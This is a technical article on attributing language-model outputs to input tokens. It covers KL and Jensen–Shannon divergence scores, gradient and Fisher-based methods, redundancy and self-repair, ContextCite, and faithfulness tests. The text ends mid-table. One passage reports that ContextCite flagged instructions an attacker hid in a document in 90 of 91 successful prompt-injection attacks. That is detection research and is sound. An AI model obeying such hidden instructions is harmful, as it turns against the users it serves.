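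The first reason is sound, but the second is only partly right. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so KL is finite unless the computer rounds a tiny probability down to zero. JSD's upper limit also compresses large effects. If masking both sentences lowered the target's probability to 0.0001 instead of 0.047, KL would triple to 9.0, while JSD would rise only from 0.60 to 0.69.

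The third reason is wrong as stated. When two distributions have no tokens in common, JSD is at its maximum, yet the best classifier makes no errors. Their conclusion, that a small JSD means the distributions are nearly indistinguishable, is still true, but KL offers the same guarantee. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which replaces reasoning tokens with padding and computes KL where the answer appears, derives it from Pinsker's inequality. For any set S of possible answers,

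| P(S) − Q(S) | ≤ √(D(P‖Q) / 2)

A KL of 0.0002 therefore guarantees that masking changed no answer's probability by more than one percentage point.

### ARC-JSD: finding the sentence behind an answer

*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies JSD to retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers a question from documents placed in its prompt. Their method, ARC-JSD, removes one sentence of the documents at a time, reruns the model on the answer it originally gave, and adds up the JSD over the answer's tokens. The sentence with the highest total is the predicted source.

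The evaluation of ARC-JSD used Qwen2 (1.5B and 7B) and Gemma2 (2B and 9B) on up to 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The documents averaged 5 sentences in TyDi QA, 51 in HotpotQA and 94 in MuSiQue. Accuracy was the share of questions for which the top-scoring sentence matched the dataset's label. The baselines were ContextCite, which fits a linear model to 32 or 256 runs with random sentences removed; MIRAGE, which uses gradients; and ALTI-Logit, which traces contributions to the logits through the layers. ARC-JSD was the most accurate, by about 10.7% on average, and up to three times as fast. It also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than KL and three other distances.

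The accuracy figures don't measure faithfulness, because the labels mark sentences that support the correct answer, not those that caused the model's answer. A method could score well by finding relevant sentences that the model ignored.

The published comparison of computation wrongly squares n, the number of model runs, in the formula for ContextCite, when computation grows in proportion to n. On MuSiQue, the formula gives ContextCite with 256 runs 7.5 times the computation of ARC-JSD. The correct ratio is about 2.7, which fits the reported speedup. With 32 runs, ContextCite needs about a third of ARC-JSD's computation on MuSiQue, although Li and colleagues found it less accurate.

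Some of the printed scores also can't be sums of JSDs. For the answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre.", the top sentence scores 41.86. Each token can contribute at most 0.693 in nats or 1 in bits, so a score of 41.86 would need at least 42 tokens, more than this answer has. The rankings may still be right if the scores differ from true JSDs only by a constant factor, but the scores lack the upper limit that was one reason for choosing JSD.

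Li and colleagues suggest reporting that the model used no evidence when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits. Such a threshold is risky when the prompt repeats evidence. In the two-sentence prompt, each sentence scores 0.024 bits, just above the threshold, although the answer depends on having at least one of them.

### From the whole distribution to the target token

The log-probability drop is one of the log-ratios that KL averages, the one for the target token y. Separating it from the rest gives

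D(P‖Q) = P(y) · drop + (1 − P(y)) · A

where A is the average log-ratio over the other tokens, weighted by their probabilities under the full prompt. Subtracting the drop from both sides gives the gap between the two measures:

D(P‖Q) − drop = (1 − P(y)) · (A − drop)

The gap is small when the target's probability is close to one. In the two-sentence prompt, masking one sentence makes the other token almost 400 times as likely, so A is −5.95. But that token starts with a probability of only 0.0001, so the gap is only 0.0007. If P(y) were 0.5, half the weight would fall on tokens other than the target, and the score could mostly reflect changes in their probabilities.

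Even when the model is nearly certain of the target, the drop in the target's probability and the KL divergence are close in absolute terms but not in proportion. Suppose masking an unimportant word lowers the target's log-odds from 9 to 8.9. The probability then drops by 0.000013, and the KL divergence is 0.0000006. Both are negligible, but the drop is about twenty times the KL divergence, so the two measures can rank weak tokens differently.

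In this formula, the KL divergence is the average amount by which masking lowers the log-probability of a next token drawn from P. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticizes *Thought Anchors* for scoring with this average, which measures how the distributions at a sentence's position changed rather than how masking affected the sentence the model wrote. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the averaging by scoring a prompt token according to how much its presence raises the probability of the actual response.

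Neither quantity necessarily matches the logical structure of a text. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) used scores from *Thought Anchors* to predict which steps in QwQ-32B's solutions to competition problems build on which earlier steps. The scores did better than chance, but not significantly better than always choosing the nearest steps.

### What KL measures when the change is small

Suppose masking adds Δᵥ to the logit of each token v. Substituting the new logits into the softmax gives an exact formula:

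D(P‖Q) = log Σ over v of P(v) · exp(Δᵥ) − Σ over v of P(v) · Δᵥ

For small changes, the first term is approximately the mean of Δ plus half its variance, both computed with weights P(v). The second term subtracts the mean, which leaves half the variance:

D(P‖Q) ≈ ½ [Σ P(v)Δᵥ² − (Σ P(v)Δᵥ)²] = ½ ΔᵀFΔ, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here p is the vector of probabilities P(v), and diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the distribution is to changes in the logits in each direction. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so the variance and the divergence are both zero.

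For small changes, the drop is approximately the mean of Δ minus Δ_y, so halving the change halves the drop but divides KL by four. JSD is approximately ⅛ΔᵀFΔ, a quarter of KL, so JSD and KL rank tokens identically when all the changes are small.

Masking usually isn't a small change. In the two-sentence prompt, masking one sentence lowers the target's log-odds by 6, and the approximation estimates the divergence as 0.002 instead of 0.048. With both sentences masked, it gives 0.009 instead of 3.05. F is computed at the full prompt, where the model is nearly certain, so the approximation has the same saturation problem as a gradient.

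### A gradient that ranks nothing

Differentiating KL, as attribution patching does with other output measures, can't replace the n extra runs. KL is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so it is at a minimum at the unchanged input, and its gradient there is zero with respect to every embedding and internal activation. Any estimate of the effect of masking based on this gradient is therefore also zero.

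KL's zero gradient at the unpatched model caused difficulties in circuit discovery, the search for the connections inside a model that produce a behaviour. Researchers had recommended KL for exact activation patching because it works for any task. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates the effect of patching a connection by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* avoided the zero gradient by using a different output measure for each task.

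Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, instead moved the point where they take the gradient. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the original prompt with those of an altered one and averages the gradients over m blends:

score of edge u → v = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ over k = 1 … m of ∇ᵥL(X′ + (k/m)(X − X′))

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the sending component's outputs on the original and altered prompts, X and X′ are the prompts' embeddings, and L is the loss, which can be KL. The paper used m = 5. The last blend is the original prompt, where the gradient of KL is zero, so only four of the five points contribute to a KL score. With m = 1, the original prompt would be the only point, and every KL score would still be zero.

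They tested the method on six tasks with GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections. For each task, they kept between 30 and 1,000 connections, or up to 2,000 if necessary, and gave the rest their activations from the altered prompt. They then measured how much of the model's task performance remained. When they used the task's own measure as the loss, EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections.

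KL did best on a task in which the model must name a category, such as "gems" for diamonds. With 2,000 connections, EAP-IG using KL recovered the model's full performance, while EAP recovered only about half. Because circuits based on exact patching did worse than EAP-IG with KL, Hanna and colleagues suspect that EAP-IG may have left out important heads that work against the right answer, which would raise performance without reproducing the model's mechanism.

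The EAP family remains a standard baseline. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares its own gradient-based method with the EAP family on twelve tasks.

### The Gauss–Newton substitute for the Hessian

A second derivative of KL does carry information at the unchanged input. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the logits with respect to the embeddings. A small change δ in the embeddings changes the logits by about Jδ, so

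D(P‖Q) ≈ ½ δᵀ(JᵀFJ)δ

Liu and colleagues prove that JᵀFJ is the exact Hessian of KL at this point. The network's curvature normally adds a term, but that term is multiplied by the gradient of KL with respect to the output, which is zero here.

For the target's log-probability g, the further term remains:

H = −JᵀFJ + Σ over v of (1[v = y] − P(v)) · ∇²ℓᵥ

where 1[v = y] is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token, and ∇²ℓᵥ is the Hessian of token v's logit. The Gauss–Newton approximation drops the sum and keeps JᵀFJ, which is easier to compute and never has negative eigenvalues. In the two-sentence prompt it is exact apart from its sign, because the logits there are linear in the two sentences. In a transformer, it discards the curvature of attention, normalisation and feed-forward layers inside the logits.

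The substitution also removes the dependence on the target token. F contains the probabilities of all tokens regardless of which one is the target, so JᵀFJ is the same whether one is explaining "Rome" or "Paris". Pramanik and colleagues allow this substitute in HETA for numerical stability. With it, HETA's curvature term measures the local version of the KL divergence that HETA already includes as a separate term.

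### Fisher Scope

Liu and colleagues turn the same matrix into a token score that needs only one backward pass. They work with the final hidden state h, which the model multiplies by W_U to get the logits. In terms of h, the Fisher matrix is W_UᵀFW_U, with eigenvalues λₖ and eigenvectors uₖ. Let Jᵢ be the Jacobian of h with respect to token i's embedding. If that embedding moves a small distance in a random direction, the expected KL is proportional to

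Σ over k of λₖ · ‖uₖᵀJᵢ‖²

Each term takes one backward pass. Fisher Scope keeps only the direction with the largest eigenvalue and scores token i as ‖u₁ᵀJᵢ‖. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, this direction accounts for about 37% of the sum of the eigenvalues, and the top ten for about 65%. Using 256 directions improved the results only slightly and took 256 times as many backward passes.

One benchmark measured how much the correct token's log-probability fell when the tokens a method ranked highest were zeroed. The drop was larger for Fisher Scope than for the plain gradient of the correct token's logit in all twelve combinations of model and task, but only by 0.01 to 0.14. Fisher Scope also beat both gradient × input and integrated gradients in eleven combinations, by 0.02 to 0.11. In the twelfth, translation with Gemma-3 4B, integrated gradients beat Fisher Scope by 0.14.

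The paper calls it surprising that a score computed without information about the target can perform best on a test about the target. It suggests that the tokens that most affect the whole distribution are also those on which its likely predictions depend most. The formula may provide a more specific reason. When only two tokens, y and z, have substantial probability, the Fisher matrix has a single important direction, the difference between their rows in W_U. Fisher Scope is then proportional to the length of the gradient of ℓ_y − ℓ_z, so it takes the target's main competitor into account, which the gradient of the target's logit alone does not.

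Fisher Scope avoids the zero gradient of KL, but like the plain gradient it describes only infinitesimal changes.

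## Where divergence scores mislead

Divergence scores avoid the estimation errors of gradients, but they can still misrepresent a prompt. They measure how far the predictions move when a single token is removed and everything else stays in place, but not the direction of the change.

### Redundancy and joint need

In the two-sentence prompt, masking either sentence alone gives a KL divergence of 0.048. These two scores add up to 0.095, but masking both sentences together gives 3.05. Each copy's score falls further as the prompt repeats the answer more often. If a third copy raises the log-odds by another 6, each copy's score falls to 0.0001, although masking all three still cuts the target's probability from near certainty to 0.047.

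Divergence scores instead overstate the total effect when an answer needs two facts together, such as who directed a film and where that person was born. Suppose the log-odds of the answer are 3 when both facts are present and −3 otherwise. Masking either fact gives a KL divergence of 2.72, and so does masking both. Each fact is credited with the whole effect, so the two scores add up to 5.43, twice the effect of masking both. The simplest function with this behaviour is g = ab at a = b = 1, where setting a, b or both to 0 lowers g by 1.

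### The cross-token error

For a quadratic g, one can work out exactly what the sum of single-token drops gets wrong. Write uᵢ for the embedding change when only token i is masked, so that the change ΔX for the whole set R is the sum of the uᵢ. The Hessian H of a quadratic is the same everywhere, and the expansion around X has no further terms:

drop from masking R = ∇g(X) · ΔX − ½ ΔXᵀHΔX

drop from masking i alone = ∇g(X) · uᵢ − ½ uᵢᵀHuᵢ

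Adding up the single drops and subtracting the joint one leaves

sum of single drops − joint drop = Σ over pairs i < j of uᵢᵀHuⱼ

The gradient and each token's own curvature cancel when the joint drop is subtracted from the sum of the single drops, because masking a token alone already measures both exactly. Correcting the sum therefore requires the blocks of H that link different tokens, and adding second derivatives within each token's own embedding doesn't help. For g = ab, the cross term is 1, which is the excess found above. For g = a + b − ab, where either input is enough, the cross term is −1, which matches single drops of 0 and a joint drop of 1.

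Language models aren't quadratic, so the Hessian H can change as tokens are masked. For two tokens and any smooth g, the error is the average of uᵢᵀHuⱼ over all combinations of masking fractions between 0 and 1. In the two-sentence prompt, this average is −2.95, but uᵢᵀHuⱼ is only −0.004 at the full prompt, so a Hessian computed there would correct almost none of the error.

With more tokens, higher-order interactions appear. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) write the effect of removing a set as a sum with one term for every non-empty subset. Ten tokens have 1,023 such terms, and masking the tokens one at a time measures ten of them. For a quadratic function, only the 45 pairwise terms among the remaining 1,013 can be non-zero.

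The KL scores of individual tokens may not sum to the score for masking them together, even when the tokens don't interact. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.5 to each of two outputs, and masking either of two tokens raises the log-odds of the first output by 0.2. Each token scores 0.005, but masking both gives 0.020, because a small KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If masking one token raises the log-odds by 0.2 and masking the other lowers them by 0.2, each still scores 0.005, but masking both gives zero. The changes in log-odds add up exactly in both cases.

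### Direction and target

The KL divergence is 0.223 whether masking a token moves the probability of a yes-or-no answer from 0.5 to 0.2 or from 0.5 to 0.8, even though the token supported the answer in the first case and worked against it in the second. Someone who deletes the top-scoring sentence to make an answer less likely could therefore make it more likely. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same defect. Pramanik and colleagues accept it deliberately because they want a score that is never negative.

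KL can also respond to changes that don't involve the target. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible outputs, the first of which is the target. The table shows the results of masking two different tokens.

| Probabilities after masking | KL divergence | Target's log-probability drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.36, 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

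KL ranks the token that has no effect on the target far above the one that does.

The signed log-probability drop fixes both problems and needs the same model runs. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the simplest score when the model's probabilities are available, averaging it over the tokens of a response. KL is better when the question concerns the whole distribution, for example whether a system prompt has any influence on the next word, but I see no reason to prefer it for explaining one particular output. The drop doesn't address redundancy or joint need, because it also comes from masking one token at a time.

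### Inputs that nobody would write

Masking a token removes its information but also damages the text, and part of the measured shift may be a reaction to the damage. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, measured how detectable such damage is inside five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They deleted words from prompts, replaced them with function words, shuffled letters or inserted irrelevant sentences, but kept the answer choices and answer text unchanged. From the earliest layers on, a linear classifier on the hidden state distinguished damaged prompts from clean ones with an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

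Garg and Beck's results don't show how much of a divergence score comes from damage to the input text. An edit can be noticeable without changing the prediction, and they altered at least 10% of the editable text, so masking one token may be less noticeable. They also didn't isolate two other possible causes, the position shifts that deletion produces and the loss of a first token that serves as an attention sink. Deletion and replacement hurt accuracy most, and replacement keeps the tokens aligned, so a large effect doesn't require a change of position.

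Better measurements exist for parts of the model. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed one attention head of Pythia-160M in three ways and examined the tokens to which it contributed most. Replacing its output with zeros shrank the final residual stream on 100% of those tokens, using its average output did so on 98.75%, and using its output from unrelated text did so on 90.66%. When the residual stream shrinks, the final normalisation amplifies everything that remains. For another head, in the last attention layer, zeroing sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had been supporting it. Only the normalisation could have caused this, so the measured effect had the wrong sign purely because of how they removed the head.

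Removing text can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of three sentences: John lives in one city, Charlie lives in another, and "he" sometimes visits a third. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. The score for the removed sentence then includes the effect of a false statement about John.

Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zeros, or freezing the normalisation during the intervention. The closest equivalent for tokens is to swap in a plausible alternative, such as one landmark for another. This keeps the input natural, but the score leaves out whatever the two landmarks have in common, as in activation patching. Training a model on masked inputs removes the mismatch, but only for that model. A low-compute check for any model is to repeat the scoring with a second kind of mask and distrust the scores of tokens whose rank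 changes.

### Models that make up for what is missing

A model can often make up for missing input. Garg and Beck trained a small attention-only transformer on uncorrupted number sequences, and it still got half its answers right with 40% of the positions corrupted. When a model can infer a masked number from its neighbours, the number's divergence score will be low even if the model normally uses it.

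The best measurements of such compensation again come from removing parts of the model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. For each attention layer, they measured its direct contribution to the logit of the most likely token. They then replaced the layer's output with its output from other prompts and measured how much that logit fell. The fall ought to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since later layers also use the output, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller.

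"The Hydra Effect" describes two ways a model compensates for a removed attention layer. In its examples, a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was removed, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally push the most likely token down, also pushed less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was incomplete at every layer past the 13th of 32, so removal still had some effect. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off parts at random and had been the leading explanation for such backups.

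Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in single heads on ordinary text. They define it as the part of a head's direct contribution that the output doesn't lose when they remove the head. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. It sometimes exceeded the head's whole contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. On average, the final normalisation alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda warn against taking that figure as precise.

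Compensation by other components can hide almost all of a mechanism's effect. In GPT-2 small, three heads copy the right name in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. Gong and colleagues report that removing all three reduces the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from a baseline of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

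Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later units oppose a component's signal all the time, and that removing the signal ends this opposition rather than switching on a backup. Whether they are right affects how to interpret a small drop. Suppose a component adds 1 to a logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3. If a later unit had been subtracting 0.7 all along, the component's net contribution in the intact model was 0.3. If a backup adds 0.7 only after the removal, the component was contributing the full 1, and the drop understates its role.

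Ahmad and colleagues studied true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. They moved these neurons step by step from their value on one statement to their value on its opposite, and tracked 81 later directions, such as single neurons. Of these, 68 changed gradually with the signal, and 52 of those moved against it. Straight lines fitted at three settings predicted two settings in between with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model, whereas a backup that switches on only after a failure would stay flat and then jump.

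This is good evidence for the directions they tested. But they chose those directions because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the counts are weak evidence of how common such opposition is. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt in GPT-2 XL, then separates the repair by heads known to suppress copying from the repair by all other remaining heads and feed-forward layers. The second group accounts for 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. It could contain both true backups and further standing opponents, so the dispute remains open.

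Ahmad and colleagues give another reason for caution about masks. Zeroing a unit, replacing it with its average, and replacing it with its value from another prompt each remove a different amount of the signal. For zeroing and averaging, the amount also depends on the prompt, so the same unit can show different drops on two prompts because the intervention was stronger on one of them.

### Answers the model already knows

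A model's weights can also contain information that the prompt states. If the model learned a fact in training, masking the sentence with that fact may not change the output.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) deliberately created this situation in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on cybersecurity documents and wrote contexts for 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each context had three passages drawn from the training documents and three from documents not used in fine-tuning. They scored the passages with four attribution methods, including ContextCite, before and after fine-tuning.

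The rankings changed a great deal. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across the methods, on a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for identical rankings. Two random orderings of six passages would score roughly 0.3. The passage scores also shifted downwards for the three methods that use the response's log-probability, but hardly moved for the fourth, TokenShapley, which works from hidden states. Trinh and colleagues then tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had trained on, but no method got more than about 52% right, where guessing gets 50%.

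They call the changed scores unfaithful because they think a passage that supports the answer should score highly whether or not the model already knows its content. I think masking measures something else, namely the effect of deleting the passage. If the deletion leaves the answer unchanged, a low score is correct, but it doesn't show that the passage is irrelevant. The low agreement may also have causes other than the new knowledge. All six passages came from a search for the same question and answer, so several probably overlap, and redundancy leaves small scores whose order changes easily. Even fine-tuning on unrelated documents might have changed their order.

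The failure to identify the training passages is more damaging, because a low score alone doesn't show why it is low. Running the model once more with the whole context removed often reveals the cause. If the answer's probability stays high, the model didn't need the context. In the two-sentence prompt the probability falls to 0.047, so the low scores come from repetition.

### Masking groups and averaging over orders

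The direct way to handle redundancy is to mask several parts of the prompt at once. Testing every pair among 50 sentences takes 1,225 runs, which is feasible for one important prompt but not for thousands. Monteiro Paes and colleagues save runs by scoring paragraphs first, splitting only the most important ones into sentences, and then continuing to phrases and words. If both copies of an answer are in one paragraph, masking that paragraph produces the full drop of 3.05. If they are in different paragraphs, each paragraph scores only 0.048, and the search may never split either one.

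Gong and colleagues' method suits this case better. They remove a known set of components, measure the effect of removing each remaining one, and rank the components by how much that effect has grown compared with the intact model. This takes two runs per candidate and two shared runs. With the three name-copying heads as the known set, the method found the eight backups with an AUC of 0.94. The best score computed from the intact model reached only 0.67, and Gong and colleagues prove that any such score can be the same for a perfectly idle backup as for an irrelevant component. The method also works on text. Masking the second sentence lowers the log-probability by 3.00 if the first is already masked, compared with 0.048 if it is not.

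Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, average the drop that each token causes over all the orders in which one could mask the tokens. In the two-sentence prompt, each sentence causes a drop of 0.048 when it goes first and 3.00 when it goes second, so its Shapley value is 1.52. The values always add up to the joint drop. For a quadratic g the average has a simple form:

Shapley value of i = drop from masking i alone − ½ Σ over j ≠ i of uᵢᵀHuⱼ

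Each cross term is split equally between its two tokens. Integrated gradients gives the same scores for a quadratic. An exact calculation needs all 2ⁿ subsets of the n tokens, so in practice one estimates the scores from a sample of subsets.

Averaging can also hide the effect of removing one input. Each input gets ½ for both g = ab and g = a + b − ab, but removing either input alone reduces the output to zero in the first case and leaves it unchanged in the second. Shapley values divide the total fairly, but predicting the effect of a single edit still requires the drop from removing that input alone.

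### ContextCite's random ablations

Cohen-Wang and colleagues built ContextCite to get useful scores for long contexts from few runs:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Draw random subsets, keeping each sentence with probability ½.
3. For each subset, run the model and compute the probability of the original response.
4. Convert the probabilities to log-odds.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present, using LASSO, a regression method that sets small weights to zero.

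The weights are the scores. They are signed and refer to the actual response. Each run tests many sentences at once. A response usually depends on only a few sentences, and in those cases the number of runs needed grows with the logarithm of the context's length. In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences.

The ContextCite paper tested its method on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini with two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries. The tests removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the response's log-probability fell. With 32 runs of the model, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradient norms, text similarity and masking one sentence at a time. By definition, no method can beat masking one sentence at a time when only one sentence is removed, but that method needs a run for every sentence, and the Wikipedia articles in one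 dataset averaged 166 sentences.

ContextCite does especially well with influences that nothing else in the prompt repeats. When an attacker hid an instruction in a document, ContextCite gave that instruction the top score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On two much smaller sets of attacks on Phi-3-mini, the rates were 90% and 85%. Its linear model predicted the effects of removing random words less well than the effects of removing random sentences, perhaps because words depend on each other more.

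Pramanik and colleagues object that ContextCite is sensitive to redundancy. It is, but less so than the masked KL score in their own method. In the two-sentence prompt the log-odds are exactly linear, so ContextCite would give each sentence a weight of about 6 and predict every combination correctly, while the KL score for each is 0.048. (They also describe it as limited to sentences, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on words.)

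A linear fit can mislead when a second copy of a sentence adds nothing. Suppose the log-odds are −3 without either copy and 3 with one or both. The best linear fit gives each copy a weight of 3 and is off by 1.5 for all four combinations. With ten copies, the best weight for each is 0.012. A fit to 32 random subsets would rarely produce even that weight, because only one subset in 1,024 leaves out all ten copies, and 32 runs have a 3% chance of including one. In the other 97% of cases, the log-odds never change and every copy scores zero. The Shapley value of each copy is 0.6, because every order of masking eventually removes the last remaining copy.

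Uniform sampling nevertheless seems the better choice for most prompts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite, which samples uniformly, with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by giving more weight to subsets that are nearly full or nearly empty. ContextCite found more influential sentences, especially with few runs.

The linear model may fail when many sentences carry the same information. One suggested check is to hold out a few random ablations and test the model's predictions on them. If ten sentences carry the same information, the model would usually pass this test, because the held-out ablations, like those used to fit it, would almost never remove all ten. A run without any context would reveal the problem.

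A divergence score computed by masking a source document can miss the document's influence when the response has already copied the relevant information. Suppose a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The second sentence follows from the first, which stays in place during every ablation, so masking the document barely affects the second sentence. Finding the source requires attributing the first sentence as well.

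## How faithfulness is tested, and how the tests mislead

Comparisons of attribution methods are only as reliable as the tests they use. Nearly all these tests change the input and check whether the attribution scores predicted the effect on the model's output. But the tests change the input in different ways, and a method that ranks first on one can rank last on another.

### Removing tokens in order of their scores

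The most common tests turn the scores into a ranking and remove the tokens one at a time. Let f be the output, usually the target's probability. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop over all N steps:

AOPC = (1/N) · Σ over i = 1 … N of [f(full input) − f(input without the first i tokens in the removal order)]

Comprehensiveness is the AOPC from removing the highest-scoring tokens first (MoRF, most relevant first). A high value is good because losing the tokens that matter should hurt the prediction early. Sufficiency is the AOPC from removing the lowest-scoring tokens first (LeRF, least relevant first). Here a low value is good because the top-scoring tokens, which remain longest, should be enough to support the prediction.

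A deletion curve plots the model's output during MoRF removal. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds tokens back, highest-ranked first, so it passes through the same inputs as LeRF removal in reverse.

Papers test faithfulness in different ways. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses only five cut-offs, from the top 10% to the top 50% of tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* counts how often the predicted label changes, and perturbs the same number of tokens for every method. Papers can also differ on whether a high or a low score is good. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good. That paper also found that removing the selected sentences had a limited effect under every method, because the models could write plausible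 text from memory.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite with two other tests. The top-k log-probability drop is how far the response's log-probability falls when the k highest-scoring sources are removed together. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023 to evaluate attributions to training data, uses random sets of removed sources. It is the Spearman rank correlation, across these sets, between the sum of the remaining sources' scores and the response's actual probability.

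### Three sets of scores for one prompt

Suppose sentences A and B state the same fact and sentence C states another. The output is 0.7 if A or B is present, plus 0.3 if C is present. The table compares three sets of scores for A, B and C: Shapley values, scores that credit only one copy of the repeated fact, and leave-one-out scores (the drop in output when each sentence is removed alone). The top-1 and top-2 columns use the drop in the output itself, and the LDS is computed over all eight subsets of the sentences.

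| Scores for A, B, C | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Top-1 drop | Top-2 drop | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley: 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.567 | 0.533 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.81 |
| One copy: 0.70, 0, 0.30 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Leave-one-out: 0, 0, 0.30 | 0.533 | 0.567 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.57 |

Each set of scores ranks first on at least one test. Comprehensiveness favours a ranking with both copies at the top, because the output falls by 0.7 only when both are removed. Sufficiency favours one with a single copy followed by C, because keeping the second copy adds nothing to the output.

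The LDS checks more combinations than the other tests, but it uses only ranks. In the two-sentence prompt from the first section, any two equal positive scores get a perfect LDS of 1. That includes the leave-one-out scores of 0.048, which add up to about a thirtieth of the joint drop.

### The model sets the limits

Correct attribution scores can get an imperfect AOPC. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two linear models of four inputs, whose correct scores are their weights. The first model, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, gets a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and a sufficiency of 0.50. The second, with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, gets 0.90 and 0.35. It does better on both measures only because it relies mostly on one input.

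Interactions between inputs also change the limits on a ranking's score. Suppose a model uses two pairs of inputs, worth 0.7 and 0.3. If it needs only one input from each pair, no ranking can exceed a comprehensiveness of 0.6. If it needs both inputs from each pair, the best ranking reaches 0.925.

Their remedy rescales the AOPC so that the worst possible ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

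The printed formula subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which would give scores from −1 to 0, but the paper's algorithm is correct. Finding the exact limits requires trying all N! orders, so in practice a beam search extends the B most promising orders one token at a time, which takes about BN² runs. B = 5 was enough for most datasets, but one set of news articles needed B = 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that this dataset contains tokens that matter only when several of them are removed together.

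In tests on twelve text classifiers, normalising AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) scores often changed which model looked most faithfully explained but rarely changed the order of methods within a model. Unnormalised AOPC is therefore usable for comparing methods on one model. At least eleven published studies have compared unnormalised scores across models.

### Soft-NC and Soft-NS

Ranking tests ignore how far apart the scores are, and they remove tokens outright. In 2024, Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan proposed Soft-NS and Soft-NC, normalised soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that treat each score sᵢ, which must lie between 0 and 1, as a probability. Soft-NS keeps token i's embedding with probability sᵢ and otherwise replaces it with zeros. Soft-NC keeps it with probability 1 − sᵢ, so high-scoring tokens tend to be zeroed out.

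Both metrics measure the shift in the next-token distribution with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1:

H(P, Q) = √(½ · Σ over v of (√P(v) − √Q(v))²)

Let H₀ be the distance after zeroing every embedding. Then

Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H after keeping tokens by score) / H₀

Soft-NC = (H after removing tokens by score) / H₀

Higher values are better for both Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that the average attribution score determines how many tokens are kept. For a prompt of m tokens, the expected number kept in Soft-NS is m times the average score. In the extreme case where a method gives every token a score of 1, Soft-NS keeps the whole prompt and Soft-NC removes all of it, so both metrics equal 1 even though the scores don't show which tokens matter.

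The paper that introduced the Grad-ELLM method measured the effect on IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Value Zeroing is a masking method that zeroes one token's representation at a time. DeepLIFT is a gradient-like method that compares activations with those from a baseline input.

| Method | Expected tokens kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
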